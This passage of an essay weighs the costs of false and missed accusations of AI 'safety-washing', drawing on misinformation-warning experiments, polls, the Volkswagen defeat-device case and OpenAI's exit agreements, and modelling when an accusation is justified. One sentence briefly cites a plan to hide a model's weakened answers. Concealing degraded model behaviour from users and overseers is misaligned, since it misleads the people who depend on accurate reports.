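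None of these cases is direct evidence of strategic silence, in which an AI company does good safety work but keeps quiet about it for fear of being called a hypocrite. Whether that happens is an open question. Even if a company did keep quiet about good safety work, critics might not be the reason. The utilities Kim and Lyon studied seem to have played down their environmental work to please investors, and an AI company's investors could similarly press it to play down expensive safety work.

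Carlos and Lewis's method would be a good way to test whether accusations make AI companies disclose less. It requires someone outside the companies to keep a list of which ones have done something creditable. The British government's AI Security Institute, for instance, knows which companies have let it test their models before release and which fixed the problems it found. If it published that list, researchers could check which companies mentioned the testing and fixes in their own reports, and whether they stopped mentioning them after a public accusation.

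## What general distrust costs, and when to accuse

When false accusations make companies say less about their safety work, the public loses information. False accusations may also teach people to ignore true warnings, and they may drive sincere researchers out of safety work or discourage them from entering it. Researchers have measured something close to the effect on the public, but the evidence about careers is mostly anecdotal.

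### General warnings and true news

No experiment seems to have tested how repeatedly hearing that AI companies' safety talk is marketing affects people. The closest evidence comes from research on fake news. A general warning about false stories, like a claim that all AI safety work is hype, doesn't tell people which statements to doubt.

In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021) tested such a warning in May 2017 on 2,994 US residents recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Most participants saw nine political headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Three were true, three were false and favourable to Donald Trump, and three were false and unfavourable to him. Some people first read general advice about misleading articles, modelled on Facebook's own. Others saw four of the six false headlines tagged "Disputed" or "Rated false",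 with the names of two fact-checking organisations. Some saw both the advice and the tags. Everyone rated each headline's accuracy from 1 to 4.

| What people saw | Change in ratings of false headlines | Change in ratings of true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| "Disputed" tags | −0.24 on tagged headlines | +0.06 (not significant) |
| "Rated false" tags | −0.34 on tagged headlines | +0.03 (not significant) |

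The general warning lowered belief in true headlines at least as much as in false ones. Both effects were small, around a tenth of a standard deviation, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The tags worked much better. Without them, 29% of people thought a false headline was accurate, compared with 19% when it had a "Disputed" tag and 16% when it had a "Rated false" tag, and the tags didn't lower belief in true headlines.

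Clayton and colleagues suggest that a general warning may bring fake news to mind or lead people to overcorrect. Eyewitnesses who are told that misinformation may have influenced them recognise fewer true details than witnesses who are not.

One hopeful detail in their figures is that the general warning no longer lowered belief in true headlines among people who saw "Rated false" tags. Perhaps readers feel less need to doubt everything when tags show them which stories are false. But this is one result among many comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

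A broader experiment in 2022 involved 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips on judging the news, or news coverage of misinformation. Each kind of post came in two versions, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated three true claims and two false ones on a four-point scale. In the United States, five of the six versions lowered belief in the false claims, by 0.14 to 0.37 points, but four of the six also lowered belief in the true claims, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. In Poland, four versions lowered belief in the true claims, and only the fact-checks lowered belief in the false ones. The posts had no clear effects in Hong Kong.

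One version of the fact-check stressed who had made the false claim, and the other stressed the claim itself. This resembles the choice between accusing a company of bad motives and criticising its work. In the United States, only the version that blamed somebody made people significantly more doubtful of true claims, but in Poland only the other version did. The experiment therefore doesn't show that it is better to criticise claims than people, though there may be other good reasons to do so.

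The American participants answered questions again a week later, and by then all the effects had disappeared. That is reassuring about a single warning, but less so about an accusation that people hear every time an AI company announces a model.

Not every experiment finds that general warnings about misinformation lower trust in accurate information. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), a review of the research, calls the support for general warnings weak. It describes an experiment by Greene and Murphy in which people read four true and four false stories about COVID-19, and a general warning did not change how truthful they thought any of them were. In *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023), however, a warning about unreliable sources lowered trust in accurate search results and left trust in misinformation unchanged. People already distrusted the misinformation,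 so their trust in it may have had little room to fall.

General warnings sometimes make people slightly more doubtful of everything, though the effect may not last. Whether this does harm overall depends on how much of what people read is true. A small loss of belief in all safety warnings would be harmful if nine out of ten were true, but helpful if nine out of ten were false.

### What Americans make of the warnings

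The theory that AI companies warn of disaster to promote themselves got plenty of publicity in 2026. In March, Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) quoted Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, on the chief executives' talk: "It's part fundraising, it's part justifying their existence". The article added that the talk might also simply be honest. In October, Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) argued that extinction warnings can also advertise the technology's power.

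Most Americans don't seem to have accepted the theory. In a September Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, 26% thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). About two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were almost certain it could. Only 22% thought the risk was very small or zero.

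People also don't need to trust AI executives to take the danger seriously. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published at the end of September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. At least 47% must therefore hold both views. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), a May poll by a political consultancy, many respondents took Elon Musk's warnings about AI seriously, but a majority didn't trust him to manage the risk. Several brought up unprompted the contradiction of warning about AI while building it.

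It is sensible both to think a technology is dangerous and to distrust the people in charge of it, because the distrust is a good reason to worry more. The combination is also evidence against the theory that accusations of safety-washing have made the public ignore warnings.

These polls can't settle the matter, because they don't show how worried people would have been if nobody had made the accusations. Politico's poll also came at an unusual time, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, when the warnings were all over the news. And believing that AI is dangerous in general is easier than acting on a particular warning. A hospital manager might believe that AI could cause human extinction and still ignore an urgent notice to update the hospital's software, mistaking it for another advertisement for a hacking model.

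### Why cynicism appeals to people

Cynics have a social advantage because other people think they are clever. In *The Cynical Genius Illusion* (2019), the psychologists Olga Stavrova and Daniel Ehlebracht found in four studies that people expect cynics to do better than others at intellectual tasks. But in data they analyzed on about 200,000 people in 30 countries, cynics generally did worse on tests of cognitive and academic ability.

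More able people tended to be cynical only in countries where cynicism was justified, while less able people were cynical regardless. Stavrova and Ehlebracht suggest that constant suspicion may be a reasonable way to avoid being cheated for someone who finds it hard to tell who is honest. These findings are averages, and the tests had nothing to do with AI, so it would be unfair to conclude that anybody who distrusts Anthropic is stupid. But a commentator who dismisses every safety claim will probably look more perceptive than one who reads the evaluation reports and accepts half of them.

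People can also resent someone who seems to behave better than they do. In *Do-Gooder Derogation* (2012), Julia Minson and Benoît Monin asked meat eaters for words they associated with vegetarians, and 47% offered negative ones. Those who expected vegetarians to feel morally superior gave more negative words. In another experiment, meat eaters rated vegetarians less favourably if they had first imagined how vegetarians would judge them.

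Something similar might happen in AI. An engineer who gives up a large salary over safety implicitly criticizes the colleagues who stay, and they may find it comforting to decide that she wanted attention. This is a guess, because Minson and Monin measured attitudes to vegetarians, not accusations against engineers. Even if it is correct, it wouldn't show whether she is right about safety.

### People who leave or never start

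A researcher who expects strangers to dismiss her work as safety-washing might choose another field, or leave after a few years. This has probably happened, but there doesn't seem to be any study of how many people have left or avoided safety work because of outside accusations.

In the studies and public resignations that do exist, most of the blame falls on employers. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. The workers struggled to get attention when everyone was rushing to launch a product. Their companies rewarded measurable results, and ethics was hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the workers depended on. Raising a problem was personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups.

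These findings support both the critics and the workers. If a company advertises its ethics team but gives it no influence over launches, a critic who calls the team ethics-washing may be right about the company but wrong about everyone on the team. Team members whose managers call them obstacles then also hear from the critic that they are frauds. A careful critic could help them by criticising the company for ignoring them.

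Well-known departures follow the same pattern. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he complained that his safety team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Coxon blamed Anthropic for racing. Neither left because outsiders had been rude about safety research. But we hear about people who resign in protest, and we would be unlikely to hear about a student who chose a different thesis topic because of that rudeness.

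Researchers could find out more by surveying people who turned down jobs in AI safety or left them within two years, and asking them to rank their reasons before the survey mentions safety-washing. They should also expect some of these decisions to be good ones, because a true accusation can steer talented people away from useless work.

### What missed cases cost

The harm done by false accusations has to be weighed against the harm done by frauds that nobody exposes. Volkswagen sold its cars in the United States as "clean diesel" for years. In May 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported the results of driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable emissions-testing equipment. One Volkswagen produced 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another produced 5 to 20 times the limit. A BMW mostly stayed within it. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted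 that about 11 million of its cars contained software that could recognise a laboratory test and reduce emissions during it. Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated that the excess pollution emitted until then by the affected cars in the United States would cause about 59 early deaths.

A reflexive cynic who called clean diesel a lie in 2010 would have been right about Volkswagen, but regulators can't do much with a complaint about the whole industry. The road tests gave them something to act on partly because the BMW did well, which showed that the equipment didn't give high emissions readings for every diesel.

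A missed case of safety-washing in AI could be more dangerous, because a company that falsely persuades everyone its filter blocks help with biological weapons can release a model that nobody would otherwise have allowed. Missed cases also waste money and talent, since a foundation that believes a benchmark measures safety, when it mostly measures general capability, may spend years paying good researchers to raise the score.

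True accusations can prevent some of this, as OpenAI's exit agreements show. On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. They also couldn't mention the agreement. This was serious because OpenAI was asking the public to trust its handling of a dangerous technology, while the people best placed to contradict it had a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

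Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anybody's earned equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed. Piper then published company documents that contained such terms and Altman's signature. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their equity, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. In early June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff speak about risks.

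Piper didn't have to establish what Altman knew. Readers could see from the documents what the agreements said, and OpenAI could fix the agreements whether or not anyone had meant to silence critics.

Other accusations that came before a correction were just as specific, such as the complaints about Grok 4's missing safety report, Anthropic's severance terms and its plan to hide Fable 5's weakened answers. It is harder to name a change that came from calling AI safety a marketing stunt. This comparison is a little unfair to the broad accusers, since a company can supply a missing report much more easily than an industry can change its values. The broad accusers may also have created some of the pressure that made companies respond to the narrow complaints.

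### Accusing everyone and checking first

Suppose AI companies make 100 safety claims, of which 30 are safety-washing. One observer denounces all 100. A second checks each claim with a method that catches 80% of the safety-washing but wrongly flags 10% of the honest claims. A third never accuses anyone.

| | Accusations | Correct | False | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuses everyone | 100 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
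| Checks first | 31 | 24 | 7 | 6 |
| Never accuses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The accuser who denounces everything is right 30% of the time, so a listener who already expected 30% of claims to be safety-washing learns nothing from him. When the person who checks makes an accusation, the chance of safety-washing rises to 77%, because 24 of her 31 accusations are correct. When she checks a claim and doesn't accuse anyone, the chance falls to about 9%, because 6 of the 69 claims she leaves alone are safety-washing.

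The zero in the top row therefore makes accusing everyone look better than it is. Someone who accuses everyone misses nothing, but nobody can use their list to decide which product to keep off the market.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how common safety-washing is. If only 5 of the 100 claims were safety-washing, the same check would catch 4 of them and wrongly flag 9 or 10 honest claims, so only about 30% of the accusations would be correct. Nobody knows what share of AI companies' claims are safety-washing. Someone who assumes nearly all of the companies are lying will trust a weak check far too much.

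### How sure an accuser should be

The right level of confidence depends on which mistake would do more harm. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is safety-washing, *F* the cost of a false accusation and *M* the cost of a missed case. Someone who accuses will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Someone who stays silent faces an expected cost of *pM*. Accusing is better when

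(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed case is four times as bad as a false accusation, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If a false accusation is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which a claim has a 30% chance of being safety-washing before anyone checks it.

| *F* to *M* | Accuse above | Before checking (30%) | After the check flags it (77%) | After the check clears it (9%) |
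|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 20% | Accuse | Accuse | Stay silent |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | Stay silent | Accuse | Stay silent |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | Stay silent | Stay silent | Stay silent |

When a false accusation would do great harm, even a fairly good check isn't quite enough. If a claim also failed a second, independent check of the same quality, the probability that the accusation was right would rise to about 96%. Two critics who have read the same leaked memo count as only one check.

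A missed case does more harm when the danger is greater. A chatbot that is ruder than its maker promised is a nuisance, while a useless filter on biological weapons could contribute to thousands of deaths. If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false accusation, the threshold for accusing falls to 1%, and the formula seems to imply that people should accuse almost every company that makes a claim about something dangerous. This is the best argument for reflexive cynicism, and many people who are frightened of AI find it persuasive.

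But *F* can grow with the danger too. A false accusation against a working filter for biological weapons might lead a company to drop the filter, or lead officials to ignore the next warning from the people who built it. If both costs are ten times higher, the threshold stays the same.

The formula also assumes that an accusation prevents the harm. If there is only a chance *h* that anyone acts on a true accusation, the benefit of accusing shrinks to *hM* and the threshold becomes *F*/(*F* + *hM*). With *F* at 1, *M* at 4 and *h* at one quarter, the threshold rises from 20% to 50%. Somebody who accuses everyone will have a very low *h*, because listeners have no reason to act on any particular charge. A person who is especially afraid of missing a case therefore has more reason to protect her credibility.

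Besides accusing a company or keeping quiet, people can ask for its evidence or pay someone to test the product. If there is a 5% chance that a filter on biological weapons is a sham, that is far too low to justify calling anyone a liar, but the risk is still far too high to ignore, so the obvious response is to test the filter. Governments can require such tests of every developer without treating any of them as guilty. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

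Accusing people of bad faith should also require stronger evidence than disputing what they claim. Wrongly calling a filter's designers frauds does more damage than wrongly saying the filter doesn't work, and a company can fix a filter without admitting to any wrongdoing. Evidence of bad motives is usually weaker too, so an accuser will often be justified in disputing a claim long before she is justified in questioning anyone's sincerity.

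### What a careful accusation contains

A careful accusation identifies the claim at issue, gives the evidence, and says what would change the accuser's mind.

A careful critic of Anthropic's scaling policy, for example, would say that Anthropic still cited the policy as proof of its caution after dropping the promise to stop unilaterally, which could mislead a reader who remembered the old version. Just calling the policy marketing would be careless. The specific charge leaves open whether Anthropic's other safeguards work and whether anyone there meant to deceive.

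The critic should give evidence that readers can examine, in this case the old and new versions of the policy and the company's statement. She should mention facts that help the accused, such as news coverage of the change at the time. She should also disclose any connection to a competitor and ask the company for its explanation before publishing. If she has checked other claims and found them sound, she should publish those results too. In an experiment with 5,271 people, warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings seem more accurate, and readers may likewise assume that a company she hasn't mentioned has passed her checks. In a second experiment, 1,568 people decided which headlines they would share, and the effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some of the true headlines as verified.

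Finally, the critic should say in advance what would make her withdraw the charge. A clause in the current policy that still required Anthropic to stop, whatever its rivals were doing, would be enough. To claim also that the original promise was never sincere, she would need different evidence, such as messages from 2023 in which executives planned to abandon it. She should be prepared to drop that claim if the messages showed them budgeting for a pause.
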